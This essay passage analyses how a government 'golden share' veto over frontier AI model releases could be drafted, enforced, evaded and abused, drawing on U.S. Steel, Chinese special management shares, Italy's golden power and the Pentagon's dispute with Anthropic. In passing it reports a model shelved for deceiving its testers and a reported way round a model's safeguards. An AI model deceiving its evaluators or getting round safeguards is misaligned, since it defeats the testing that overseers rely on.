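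The bigger obstacle is that developers have little reason to volunteer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as a promise to admit outside evaluators but not to slow down unless the whole industry does. If only one company accepted a veto, it would face delays while its competitors kept releasing models. Investors might object too. The chief executive of Ziel, one of the companies Thomas discusses, said that many were reluctant to fund it. But they disliked having no votes at all, and a safety veto would not require them to give up their votes.

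Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has already obtained something similar from OpenAI, which needed to know that she would not oppose its 2025 reorganisation. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), her conditions included the safety committee's power to halt releases. On safety and security issues, directors of the commercial company must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Her office also gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

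Jennings thus strengthened a private veto without holding it herself, which limited her opportunities to misuse it. But she had this leverage because Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had a nonprofit parent.

### Keeping the share in the charter

Delaware gives a class of stock its own vote on any charter amendment that would harm its special rights, so the government could block a direct repeal. A merger is more dangerous because a developer could merge into a new company whose charter contains no golden share, and the old share would disappear. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a class vote on a merger because the charter covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise." A safety charter should include those words.

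A charter can also require a higher majority for changes. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an earlier version of the company's charter that set a special voting threshold for changes to the trust's powers. But other parts of a company's structure can weaken this protection. Mowshowitz reads the current arrangement as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

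The company also needs protection from the government. Thomas explains that Delaware allows a charter to restrict who may own a share, provided the restriction is not "manifestly unreasonable." A charter could keep the share from moving to a department that buys AI models. Delaware also broadly allows a company to redeem stock when a stated event occurs, so it would be easy to write a sunset clause under which the company buys the share back for a dollar on a chosen date.

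### Federal contracts, subsidies and the power to hold shares

Even if a developer is willing to issue the share, a federal agency needs authority from Congress to accept it. The Commerce Department could arguably accept a free share, because it may accept gifts of property that help its work and it houses the government's testing body for AI models. Federal law forbids agencies from acquiring a corporation to act as a federal agency without specific permission from Congress, but that rule is unlikely to apply because a developer that had issued one veto share would still be a private business.

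The executive branch has taken stakes in companies without waiting for clear legal authority. By November 2026 the federal government held stakes in 40 companies, according to Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*. The Intel stake shows how uncertain the legal basis can be. As LPE Project explains, the CHIPS Act authorised grants but did not mention exchanging them for shares. The Commerce Department argued that its discretion over paying grants included the power to ask for equity in return. Congress had considered but not adopted an amendment requiring such stakes. By contrast, the bank rescue law of 2008 explicitly authorised investments. Intel warned investors that a court or a later administration could find the deal "unauthorized, void, or voidable."

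LPE Project also quotes the lawyer Peter Harrell, who thinks the government has "colorable legal authority," meaning an arguable case, to take stakes in private companies. That may be enough for a passive investment like the one in Intel, which received the money and had little reason to challenge the deal. But it is a weak basis for a veto, because the first time the government blocked a valuable model, the developer would have a strong financial reason to argue that the share was never valid.

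The government could demand a golden share as a condition of a contract or subsidy, such as a large order for AI services. This would bind only companies that wanted the money. The share would be easier to defend if it covered only the models the government was buying. Funding a company does not guarantee public oversight of it. The Intel agreement requires the government to support management's nominees and proposals, with a few exceptions, and it ended the government's right to recover some earlier grants.

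### Why CFIUS needs a foreign investor

Section 721, the law behind the U.S. Steel share, began with the Japanese company Fujitsu's attempt to buy the American chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. Fujitsu abandoned the purchase in 1987 under political pressure, and opponents complained that the government had no legal power to stop such deals. Congress gave it that power the next year, according to *The Nippon-U.S. Steel Case Tests Presidential Power to Block Foreign Investment* (Abdelhady, 2025).

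Before prohibiting a deal, the president must find credible evidence that the foreign person acquiring an interest in an American business might take action that threatens national security. The president must also find that other laws, apart from a statute on emergency economic powers, do not give adequate authority to address the threat. If only Americans are investing in a developer, the president cannot make the first finding, however dangerous its models are.

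CFIUS might gain jurisdiction over a developer if a foreign fund bought part of it. Since 2018 the committee has been able to review some minority investments, including those that give a foreign investor a board seat or access to sensitive technical information. But any condition it imposed should address the danger from that investor. A ban on sending model weights to the investor's country would meet that test, while a veto over every release in the United States would be hard to connect to the investment.

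Judges might never enforce that limit because they can review so little of a CFIUS decision. *Nippon Steel’s unprecedented resurrection*, by the law firm Freshfields, notes that Nippon and U.S. Steel sued over President Biden's ban, but Trump's approval ended the case before any ruling. Freshfields also asks whether the government's rights under the golden share come from the statute or from its position as a shareholder. Trump wrote that he holds the share "pursuant to the National Security Agreement," but the powers he delegated are in the charter. The source of the rights could determine which court hears a dispute.

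### An act of Congress

Congress could settle most of these questions. It could authorise a named office to hold the share, require every developer above a threshold to issue one, override conflicting state law, and set deadlines and fines. The president could not do this alone. During the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize steel companies, including U.S. Steel, to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court struck down the order in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). As Abdelhady explains, Congress had not authorised seizure as a way to settle labour disputes and had refused to. An order forcing developers to issue golden shares would face the same objection.

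A statute would not remove the president's power to dismiss the official who used the veto, and it would still have to satisfy the rest of the Constitution.

### Free speech, conditions and takings

Free speech is the most serious constitutional objection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Courts have not settled whether it also protects model weights, since these are numbers that people use to run a program but rarely read. A developer could argue that it expresses itself by choosing how a model answers. Courts are also especially suspicious of government orders that stop publication in advance.

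The objection would be strongest against a veto based on a model's political answers, and such a veto would almost certainly fail. A veto based on help with biological weapons has a much better chance, because the government's concern would be what people could do with the model rather than an opinion. The objection is also stronger against a veto over publishing weights than against one over internal use, which reaches no audience.

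The Supreme Court held in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that a film censor must decide quickly, go to court to keep a ban in place, and prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. The illustrative clause has a short deadline but leaves it to the developer to sue. A legally safer version would cancel an objection after five working days unless the government had asked a court to uphold it. This would take the government some effort, but it would discourage objections that officials could not support.

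The related doctrine of unconstitutional conditions generally bars officials from making people give up a constitutional right in return for a contract, grant or permit. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require American groups receiving money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition reached beyond the programme the money paid for. By the same reasoning, the government could probably insist on testing a model it was buying, but would have a weaker case for demanding a veto over all of the company's releases in return for an unrelated contract. The objection has little force if a company truly volunteered the share. If the company agreed under pressure, the objection may be legally strong but rarely reach a judge, because a company that needs the benefit will usually sign.

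The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) shows how separating voting control from a claim on profits complicates that rule. If a company has 100 million shares worth $2 each, the government would pay $200 million for all of them, or $102 million for a controlling 51 percent. But Anthropic's two controlling shares have no claim on profits, so Porcaro thinks compensation for seizing both might be far below the $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic was seeking, though he expects lawsuits and a sceptical court.

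A compulsory golden share would take much less than that. Nobody would surrender an existing share, and the company could still do almost everything it did before. A 90-day objection to one model would probably not count as a taking either. In a 2002 case about land at Lake Tahoe, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building did not automatically require compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), however, the court treated trade secrets as property and held that the government could owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential. If officials published a developer's training methods after promising secrecy, the government could therefore owe the developer a large sum.

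### What a stock exchange listing changes

A listed developer that issues a golden share must protect its public investors, which U.S. Steel did not have to do because it had a single owner when it issued its share. Nasdaq's Rule 5640, as quoted in Securities Law Blog's *Nasdaq And NYSE MKT Voting Rights Rules* (2019), forbids a company to "disparately" reduce or restrict existing public shareholders' votes by issuing new stock. The New York Stock Exchange has a similar rule, and both generally prohibit preferred stock with extra votes, according to the law firm Cooley's guide *Companies Implementing Super-Voting Preferred Stock as Stockholder Meeting Solution* (2023). Shareholders cannot cure a violation by voting for it, according to Securities Law Blog.

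A narrow safety veto might not violate these rules, because shareholders do not ordinarily vote on model releases and so would lose no vote. A veto over mergers or the election of directors would be much riskier. The share needs protection against charter amendments, but that protection should cover only changes to the share's own terms. A company should ask the exchange for its view before issuing the share.

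The easiest time to issue a golden share is before a company goes public. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) says the company would issue the founders' share immediately before completing its offering, so public investors would know about it when they bought. Anthropic is now listed, and a golden share issued today would surprise existing shareholders.

Listing also makes each notice market-sensitive. An official who knows that a major model is about to be released, or that an examiner has found it dangerous, could profit by trading the company's shares. The charter should limit who may see a notice, and those officials should be barred from trading the shares until the company has announced the result.

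### From notice to penalty

Under the ten-day clause, with a private examiner and the extra duty to go to court, enforcement would run as follows.

| Stage | Working days | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and evidence | 0 | The developer sends its notice and gives access to the model and all test results. | A developer that sends no notice never starts the clock. |
| Examination | 1 to 7 | The examiner tests the model and decides whether to certify a danger. | There is no time for a large new trial. |
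| Objection | 8 to 10 | The official objects in writing or lets the deadline pass. | An official can favour a company by staying silent. |
| Emergency court order | 11 to 15 | The government asks a judge to uphold the objection. The developer can ask the judge to suspend it. | The judge must assess technical evidence within days. |
| Full hearing | Weeks or months later | A judge decides whether the evidence meets the published grounds. | The model may be obsolete by then. |
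| Penalty | After a breach | A court punishes anyone who disobeyed its order. | The charter cannot impose a criminal penalty. |

Failing to give notice is the worst breach, because the government cannot stop a release it does not know about. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on developing and deploying frontier models can be verified, reported and independently audited. To check for missing notices, an auditor could compare the developer's records of who had access to each model with the list of models the developer had reported. The chief executive could also certify to the government every three months that the list was complete. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency on an important matter is already a crime, so a chief executive who knowingly certified an incomplete list could be prosecuted without a new law.

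Unless the charter expressly gives the government a right to see test results, the government would have to rely on Delaware's general rule that shareholders may inspect a company's records for a proper purpose. A company that resists can force shareholders to sue, and the dispute could last many times longer than the ten days.

If a developer ignores an objection, the government can sue in federal court or in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes. A judge can issue an emergency order within a day or two if a release is imminent, and the government's case would be strong if the weights were about to become public, since no later judgment could recover them. The Court of Chancery can also reach a full trial quickly. When Twitter sued Elon Musk in July 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, the court scheduled a trial for October, three months later.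 That is very fast for a lawsuit of that size, but it is a long time to withhold a frontier model.

The developer has a harder choice of court. If it sued a federal official in Delaware's courts, the official could move the case to a federal court. The statute that lets federal judges review most agency decisions does not cover the president's own decisions, which is another reason to give the veto to an office below the president. The government might also argue that the share is a contract, so the dispute belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money and could not easily clear a model for release. In April 2025 the Supreme Court provisionally accepted a similar argument about cancelled education grants. A charter cannot give a federal court powers that Congress has not given it, so only a statute could fully guarantee the quick appeal that the illustrative clause assumes.

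Disputes over a share obtained through CFIUS could go to another court. Abdelhady notes that challenges to the president's actions under Section 721 go exclusively to the federal appeals court in Washington. In the Ralls case, that court ruled almost two years after President Obama's order.

Enforcing the share also requires someone willing to sue. In January 2025, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, although the Supreme Court had just upheld the law, as Abdelhady recounts. A president could likewise ignore a breach by a friendly developer. The charter or a separate contract could therefore let the private examiner ask the Court of Chancery to enforce the notice and waiting rules. Ordinary shareholders might also sue directors who broke the charter, but they would often profit from the forbidden release. Members of the public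 who did not own shares would probably have no right to sue.

The final weakness is that ordinary damages for ignoring the veto would be tiny, because a shareholder with no claim on profits loses no money when a company releases a model. The parties could agree on a sum in advance, but courts generally refuse to enforce one that is plainly a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of loss. CFIUS can impose fines as large as the value of the original transaction for a breach of a national security agreement, but only where it had jurisdiction over the deal. For a voluntary share, the strongest sanction would be for disobeying a court order, because a judge can impose daily fines and even jail the people responsible, so the government would need to get an order before the release.

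### After a model has escaped

A clause like U.S. Steel's, which voids an unapproved act, does little once a developer has released a model's weights, because people can run a copy without legal title to it. A court order against the developer does not bind the thousands of people who have already downloaded the weights, many of them abroad.

The charter can prepare for this with practical controls. The developer could keep final weights in a system that will not publish them until two people approve, one of them from the examiner's staff. This would stop a hurried executive, though probably not a determined group of engineers with access to another copy. For hosted models, every customer contract should let the developer suspend access immediately after an objection, so that it could switch off the service within hours without breaking those contracts.

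### Ways round the veto

A developer that dislikes the veto can look for a route that the charter does not cover.

| Way round | Drafting answer | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Acting through a subsidiary or partner | Apply the rules to every company the developer controls. Treat giving weights to a partner as a release. | A partner can train its own model with the developer's help. |
| Licensing the model elsewhere | Require notice before the first transfer to any outsider, in any country. Make the licensee accept suspension. | A foreign licensee may keep its copy and ignore an American court. |
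| Splitting a release into small updates | Measure each version against the last one notified. | New tools or more computing time can make an unchanged model more dangerous. |
| Reincorporating abroad | Require consent to any move, merger or asset transfer that would remove the share. | Founders and staff can leave and start a new company. |
| Calling a release a test | Cap the number of testers and the length of the test. Require a written test plan and forbid testers to pay. | A large test can still cause harm. |

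A charter binds only the company that adopted it, so its subsidiaries could fall outside the share's reach. A safety charter could address this by copying the Rolls-Royce rule on subsidiaries. Deciding where to put the share in a conglomerate is harder. A golden share in Google's parent, Alphabet, would attach to a company that also runs a search engine and YouTube. A share in a subsidiary that develops AI would be narrower, but Alphabet could move the next model to another subsidiary. It would be better to put the share in the parent and limit the decisions on its list to those about AI models.

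Licensing is most dangerous when the developer hands over weights, because it cannot switch off a foreign company's copy. The charter should therefore treat a transfer of weights to even one licensee as publication, with the full waiting period. A partner that trains a new model on the developer's outputs or hires its researchers would still escape the veto, and a clause broad enough to prevent this would restrict ordinary research and employment.

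The rule on updates needs a similar extension, because a developer can give an old model access to a laboratory robot, or let it work on a problem for a week instead of an hour, without changing its weights. The charter could require notice when a new tool or a large increase in computing time pushes the whole system past a published test level. But customers can add their own tools, and neither the developer nor the examiner will anticipate all of them.

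A company can change its legal home fairly easily. According to Americans for Financial Reform, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz moved its incorporation to Nevada and has urged others to follow. Musk moved Tesla and SpaceX to Texas and incorporated his AI company, xAI, in Nevada. The group also says Texas now lets companies block many shareholder lawsuits by requiring plaintiffs to own a large amount of stock. A golden share should therefore survive a move to another state or country, and any new charter should repeat its terms. Otherwise, a developer could keep the share but move somewhere it is harder to enforce.

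The illustrative clause needs an exemption so that outside testers, who find dangers that a company's own staff miss, do not count as customers. But a developer could exploit this exemption by signing up 50,000 users as "testers" and charging them for subscriptions. Limiting it to perhaps 200 people for 30 days, with no payment from them, would allow serious testing but rule out a commercial launch. Larger trials would need notice. The limit would have to cover all tests of the same model combined, or the developer could run 250 tests of 200 people each.

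A developer's charter cannot bind people who leave the company. If several senior researchers resigned and raised money for a new developer, the new company would start without a golden share, and the government would have to persuade it to issue one.

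## How a narrow veto turns into political control, and which limits help

Developers are not the only ones who can get round a charter. An official with a veto over dangerous releases may also want cheap software for the army or a chatbot that is kinder to the president, and the veto gives that official something to trade. A narrow veto can grow into political control in five ways:

- The holder stretches a definition, for example by calling an unwelcome political answer a danger to the public.
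- The holder threatens to use the veto in order to win something unrelated.
- The veto passes to someone with different aims, although its wording stays the same.
- A later amendment adds more decisions, more grounds or more companies.
- The government has a financial interest in the company, which gives it a reason to favour or hold back a product whatever the danger.

Recent cases in China, Italy and the United States illustrate all five, although none of them involved a veto limited to AI safety.

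### China's 1 percent shares

China calls the small stakes that its state bodies take in internet companies "special management shares." In 2016, China's media regulator advised state groups to demand at least 1 percent of a company, a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). In 2017, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, ordered all internet news providers to adopt the system, according to Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares*.

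One of the best-known stakes is in a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The subsidiary holds some of the licences for Douyin and Toutiao, two of ByteDance's most popular Chinese apps, according to NDTV. A state-owned company bought 1 percent of the subsidiary and got the right to name one of its three directors, though an ordinary shareholder with 1 percent of the votes could not normally elect any. The state-owned company chose Wu Shugang, a Communist Party member, who gained a say in strategy, acquisitions and the use of profits, and some control over content, according to AsiaFundManagers.

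The journalists Oster and Osawa reported that investors and lawyers in China expected similar deals at Tencent, Alibaba and Kuaishou. In January 2023 a state entity bought 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary. According to The Irish Times, the aim was to tighten control over content on Alibaba's video site, Youku, and its web browser.

Officials first used these shares to supervise news sites, then extended them to companies offering short videos and later a browser. Once a government has drafted one golden share, it can easily ask other companies for the same terms. The shares are a poor example of a narrow power widening at one company, because officials wanted to review content from the start.

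A board seat is the clearest thing to leave out of a safety veto, because a director can influence decisions well beyond any list the veto covers. In Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, the law professor Angela Zhang said that the stakes in ByteDance and Sina came with both a director and veto rights over important decisions.

### Ownership and narrow vetoes

R Street argues that a minority stake of any size becomes a powerful means of control when the government also has political influence over business decisions. China would have been good evidence for this, but its essay relies mainly on European companies in which governments owned substantial equity.

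Germany kept a substantial stake in Deutsche Telekom after privatising it in 1996. According to R Street, the company used its government backing to lobby for rules that protected its old copper network, and German broadband fell behind as a result. The company could do this without any official using a veto. When production of the Airbus A380 ran more than two years late, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over which country's workers would lose their jobs. A veto over a few safety decisions would not have given either leader a formal say in job cuts.

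The government's veto at U.S. Steel explicitly covered plant closures. The Granite City episode therefore shows that a government will use a broad veto to protect jobs, but not whether it could use a narrow one the same way. R Street makes a stronger argument when it warns that AI models influence what people believe, so power over a developer could become power over public information. Chinese officials wanted stakes in news and video apps for much the same reason.

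Deutsche Telekom is more useful as a warning about governments holding a financial stake. In The Wire China, Zhang argues that a government with a stake in an AI lab may hesitate to act against it, including on safety. She also describes how China's national AI fund, which was reportedly close to investing in DeepSeek, could use its money to tie the developer's models more closely to Chinese chips. A government that owned part of one developer might block a competitor's model. It might also let its own company release a dangerous model, which would be harder to notice because it would require no action from the official.

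### UniCredit and Banco BPM

Italy's "golden power" lets the government block or set conditions on deals in strategic industries. The power comes from a statute rather than a share, and it has grown since 2012. Successive changes extended it from defence and strategic assets to energy, transport, telecommunications, technology, and finally banking and insurance, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Golden Power 2026*.

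In November 2024 UniCredit, Italy's second-largest bank, announced an offer for a smaller rival, Banco BPM. The government allowed the deal on April 18, 2025, but attached conditions. UniCredit challenged them in an administrative court in Rome, which partially upheld the appeal on July 12, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *UniCredit, the Tar partially upholds the Golden Power appeal*.

| Condition | Apparent aim | Court's decision |
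|---|---|---|
| End UniCredit's business in Russia within nine months | Keep Italian savings from supporting Russia's war economy | Upheld |
| Keep the current share of Italian securities in the funds of Anima, Banco BPM's asset manager | Keep savings invested in Italy | Upheld |
| Do not reduce lending relative to deposits for five years | Protect loans to households and small companies | Sent back, because the government had not justified the five years |
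| Do not reduce either bank's project finance, with no end date | Protect funding for large projects | Sent back, because it amounted to direct intervention in UniCredit's own business policy |

Only the Russian condition is obviously connected to national security. The government defended the others by stretching the definition of national security to include economic security. It may also have had interests of its own. Ropes & Gray describes the Anima condition as a commitment on sovereign bonds, and the Italian state is the borrower on Italian ones. Za and Fonte report in *UniCredit dropped appeal against Italy-set terms for Banco BPM bid, document shows* that the bid had also derailed the government's plan to merge Banco BPM with Monte dei Paschi, a bank the state had bailed out.

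UniCredit withdrew its offer ten days after the ruling and blamed the golden power, according to Fortune's *UniCredit withdraws offer to buy rival Banco BPM, blaming Italy’s government* (2025). The economy minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, later attributed the decision to resistance from the French bank Crédit Agricole, Banco BPM's largest investor. Both may have contributed. The conditions had one result that a security official could defend. UniCredit has since stepped up its withdrawal from Russia, after resisting pressure from regulators for years, according to The News International's *EU commission promises ‘enforcement actions’ against Italy* (2026).

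The European Commission had approved the merger under EU competition rules in June 2025, with conditions of its own. In July it gave Italy a preliminary warning that the government's terms might break EU law (Stolton and Sirletti, 2025, *EU warns Italy over meddling in UniCredit’s Banco BPM takeover*). In November it opened a second case, against the golden power law as it applies to banks, and warned in its *November infringements package* (2025) that the law risked "unjustified interventions on economic grounds."

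In January 2026, Italy changed the law so that the government must wait for the Commission and the European Central Bank to finish their reviews before it blocks a banking deal or attaches conditions. But the amendment also added "national economic and financial security" to the interests that can justify intervention. Officials had already stretched the old wording to cover economic policy, and the amendment wrote their reading into the statute. Ropes & Gray thinks the reform arguably gives the government more discretion.

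On December 1, 2026, the Commission was still studying Italy's reply and the case over the UniCredit conditions was still open, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *UniCredit*. UniCredit had given up its bid more than sixteen months earlier.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

The American case began as a contract negotiation. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the department asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

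On February 24, 2026, the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply chain risk and stop the department's partners from working with it. Although that label would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, he also warned that he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

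Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors.

The statute Hegseth cited defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. In a four-page memo, the department argued that Anthropic's contract terms met this definition because they gave the company an "operational veto." Judge Rita Lin rejected that reading in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She wrote that Congress was worried about covert acts such as hidden code, whereas Anthropic had openly stated what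 it would not agree to.

The department also changed who assessed the risk. Its regulations give that job to the under secretary for intelligence, but the memo came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael said a reorganisation had given his office the responsibility. The power thus moved to an official who wanted something from the company, with no change to the statute or the regulations. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

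Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and violated the supply chain statute. Hegseth had also designated the company under a second law, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation 2–1 on September 25. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and found it reasonable to exclude a company that refused those uses, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026). The judges took seriously Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation.

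Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the decision, arguing that it gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expected the court to rehear the case because it has reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the president (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

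Hegseth had a reasonable point that a government should be able to reject a military supplier whose terms it dislikes. Lin agreed that the department could choose another supplier, but she objected to the penalties that went further than ending the contract.

Hegseth had these powers without a golden share, and a carefully written charter would not have removed any of them. If the government had also held a veto over Anthropic's releases, he could have threatened the company's sales to every customer, not only its work for the government and military contractors.

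### What a threatened delay is worth

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, according to its securities filing of November 2. If a delayed model would have brought in a fifth of this, or $37 million a day, a 30-day hold would cost about $1.1 billion in revenue. The one-fifth is an assumption, and the true share would depend on the model.

Suppose an official hints that a release will go more smoothly if the company gives the government a discount worth $300 million. If the company believes the alternative is a 30-day hold, it saves about $800 million by agreeing. It would rather grant any unrelated demand that costs less than the delay, and the official risks very little by asking.

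The actual loss could be smaller, because some customers would buy the new model a month late and the company would save some computing costs. It could be larger if customers moved to a competitor and stayed there. The company also has to judge whether the official is bluffing. If it puts the chance of a hold at one in four, its expected loss is only about $280 million, and the discount is no longer a good deal. But an official who expects to bargain repeatedly could delay one model just to make later threats believable.

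A fixed veto also becomes a stronger threat as the company grows. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, so a 30-day hold would have cost it about $90 million on the same assumptions. That cost would have risen about twelvefold in a year with no change to the charter.

Anthropic's refusal in February shows that companies weigh more than money. It had an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million, and it says the designation has lost it billions of dollars in business. But it considered the two restrictions part of why its founders started the company. A company may refuse a demand that threatens its identity but agree to a quiet favour, so the abuses that reach the newspapers are probably not typical.

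### A closed list and no claim on profits

A closed list names every decision and ground the veto covers, and the holder cannot add to it. If the Italian government had been limited to named dangers, such as money reaching Russia's war economy, it would have had no basis for regulating UniCredit's lending. A closed list would have changed little in China, where officials would have included content in the list. A list also restrains an official only if someone else can enforce it in time. The American statute already had a fairly tight definition, and Hegseth still applied it to a contract dispute.

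Limiting the veto to listed dangers reduces safety because the list will omit dangers that nobody foresaw. It might not cover a model that deceives its testers, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved. The charter could allow additions that both the company and an independent examiner accept, but apply them only to models that enter training afterwards. That would stop an official from inventing a ground for blocking a release already under review, but the first model with a new kind of danger could still be released.

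Removing the share's economic rights barely reduces safety and may improve it, because the government would not lose dividends by refusing a release. This limit addresses the Deutsche Telekom problem and Zhang's worry about lenient regulators. It would not have prevented the abuses in the other cases, because the American government did not rely on a stake in Anthropic, and Italy's apparent interests were in its bonds and a rival merger, not in UniCredit's profits.

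The limit also has to cover the whole government. A golden share without dividends would not remove the conflict of interest at OpenAI if a public fund also accepted the company's offer of a 5 percent stake.

### Short deadlines with approval by default

A short deadline makes a threat less valuable. If an objection lapses after five working days unless the government goes to court, an official acting alone can add about a week of delay. On the assumptions above, that would cost Anthropic about $260 million instead of $1.1 billion. The notice period could add to the cost.

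In the February dispute, the official set the company a deadline and threatened it with an exclusion that had no end date. A fixed limit on the exclusion's length would have weakened his position considerably.

But a short deadline probably reduces safety more than any other limit. The model is released when the deadline passes, even if the examiner is ill or three developers give notice in the same week. Suppose, for illustration, that an examiner misses 10 percent of serious dangers in one week of testing but only 5 percent in three. Of 20 dangerous models, one week of testing would let two through, and three weeks would let one through. The extra two weeks would cost a company like Anthropic about $520 million per release, including releases of safe models.

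No deadline avoids this trade-off, but the charter can reduce the political risk of a longer review by letting the examiner extend the period once, for a fixed time, to finish a named test. The official should not have that power, because an extension would give the official as much leverage over the developer as any other delay.

### Published reasons

In June 2026 the government temporarily restricted access to Claude Fable 5. It told Anthropic it had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards but provided no evidence or details, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. The essay adds that it was unclear who had the authority to decide. Officials may have been right about the danger, but outsiders had no way to tell. A duty to publish reasons would have forced someone to take responsibility for the decision.

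Written reasons helped in the Department of War dispute. Michael complained in his memo that Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press," and Judge Lin treated this as evidence that the government was punishing criticism. An official who knows that a judge will read the memo has to find a better reason for the action or drop it.

The official has to give reasons only when objecting. If a company gives in to a threat, the official never has to object, so there is nothing to publish. The public knows what Hegseth said on February 24 because Anthropic refused and then sued. A charter could require both sides to record every contact about a pending release and publish the record after 90 days. Both sides could still agree to hide a conversation, but leaving it out of the record would breach the charter, and an employee could report it.

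Publishing a detailed account of how to bypass a safeguard would help people bypass it, so the public version could name the harm and give the test result without describing the method.

### Court review

The Italian court stopped part of the government's expansion into economic policy but left the Anima condition in place. The court took twelve weeks, which is much too long for a model release.

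The American courts acted faster at first but disagreed with each other. Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26, but on April 8 the appeals court in Washington refused to pause the designation under the second law (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). By June the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology, according to MeriTalk, so Lin's final ruling in August came too late to prevent much of the effect. A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026).

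Judges are often reluctant to second-guess officials on national security. They would find it easier to decide whether a test result exceeded a published threshold than whether the military could trust a company, though judges may still disagree about the evidence.

A judge can also make a dangerous mistake by suspending a justified objection, especially when the developer wants to publish a model's weights. The charter could therefore provide for quick suspension of objections to hosted releases but keep weights private until a full hearing. This would be safer, but it would leave officials with more bargaining power over developers that publish weights.

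### A ban on unrelated conditions

This limit addresses threats most directly. It would have ruled out Hegseth's use of a sabotage law to obtain contract terms, Italy's conditions on lending, and BP's promises to the British government about jobs and offices over Britoil. Italy's conditions would have been the easiest to challenge, because the government wrote them in a decree and a judge could have tested each one.

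A private demand is much harder to police. A company that expects to save $800 million by agreeing has little reason to complain. The charter could make any concession unenforceable unless the official had published it as a condition of the release. The company could then promise a discount, release its model and refuse to honour the promise. An official who expected this would have less reason to ask. The protection is incomplete because the company might keep its promise if the same official could review its next model, and a favour provided before the release is hard to undo.

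Michael's double role as negotiator and risk assessor also strengthens the case for keeping the veto away from officials who buy AI models.

A strict ban on conditions that look unrelated to the original concern could rule out useful safeguards. Suppose a test finds that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The official might reasonably ask for better protection against theft of the weights, even though the test concerned the model's answers to users. Under a strict ban, the official would have to either block the model or allow its release with weak security. The charter could avoid this by permitting a condition if the examiner certifies that it reduces a listed harm.

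### Equal terms for all developers

Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. But the government conceded in Lin's court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. A rule requiring the same treatment for the same technical risk would have made it hard for the department to justify singling out one company.

Equal terms also make delay less harmful to a developer, because customers have less reason to leave if its competitors have to wait just as long. But every major developer would need the same charter provisions, and equal terms don't protect an industry from a government that wants to control all of it. China, for example, took similar stakes in one internet company after another.

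The safety risk is that an early mistake becomes a precedent. If the veto holder allowed a model and later learned that it was dangerous, a competitor could still demand the same treatment for its own model. The charter should allow a stricter decision when the holder explains what has changed, and the examiner should confirm that the new evidence is real.

### A sunset clause

An expiry date mainly protects against a change of holder and gradual amendment. With one, Italian politicians would have had to justify the whole golden power again at each renewal, instead of only adding industries to it, though they might well have renewed it anyway. In the United States, if the veto expired a few months into each presidential term, a new president would have to ask the company to renew it. The company could refuse if it distrusted the new holder, at least if it had issued the share voluntarily.

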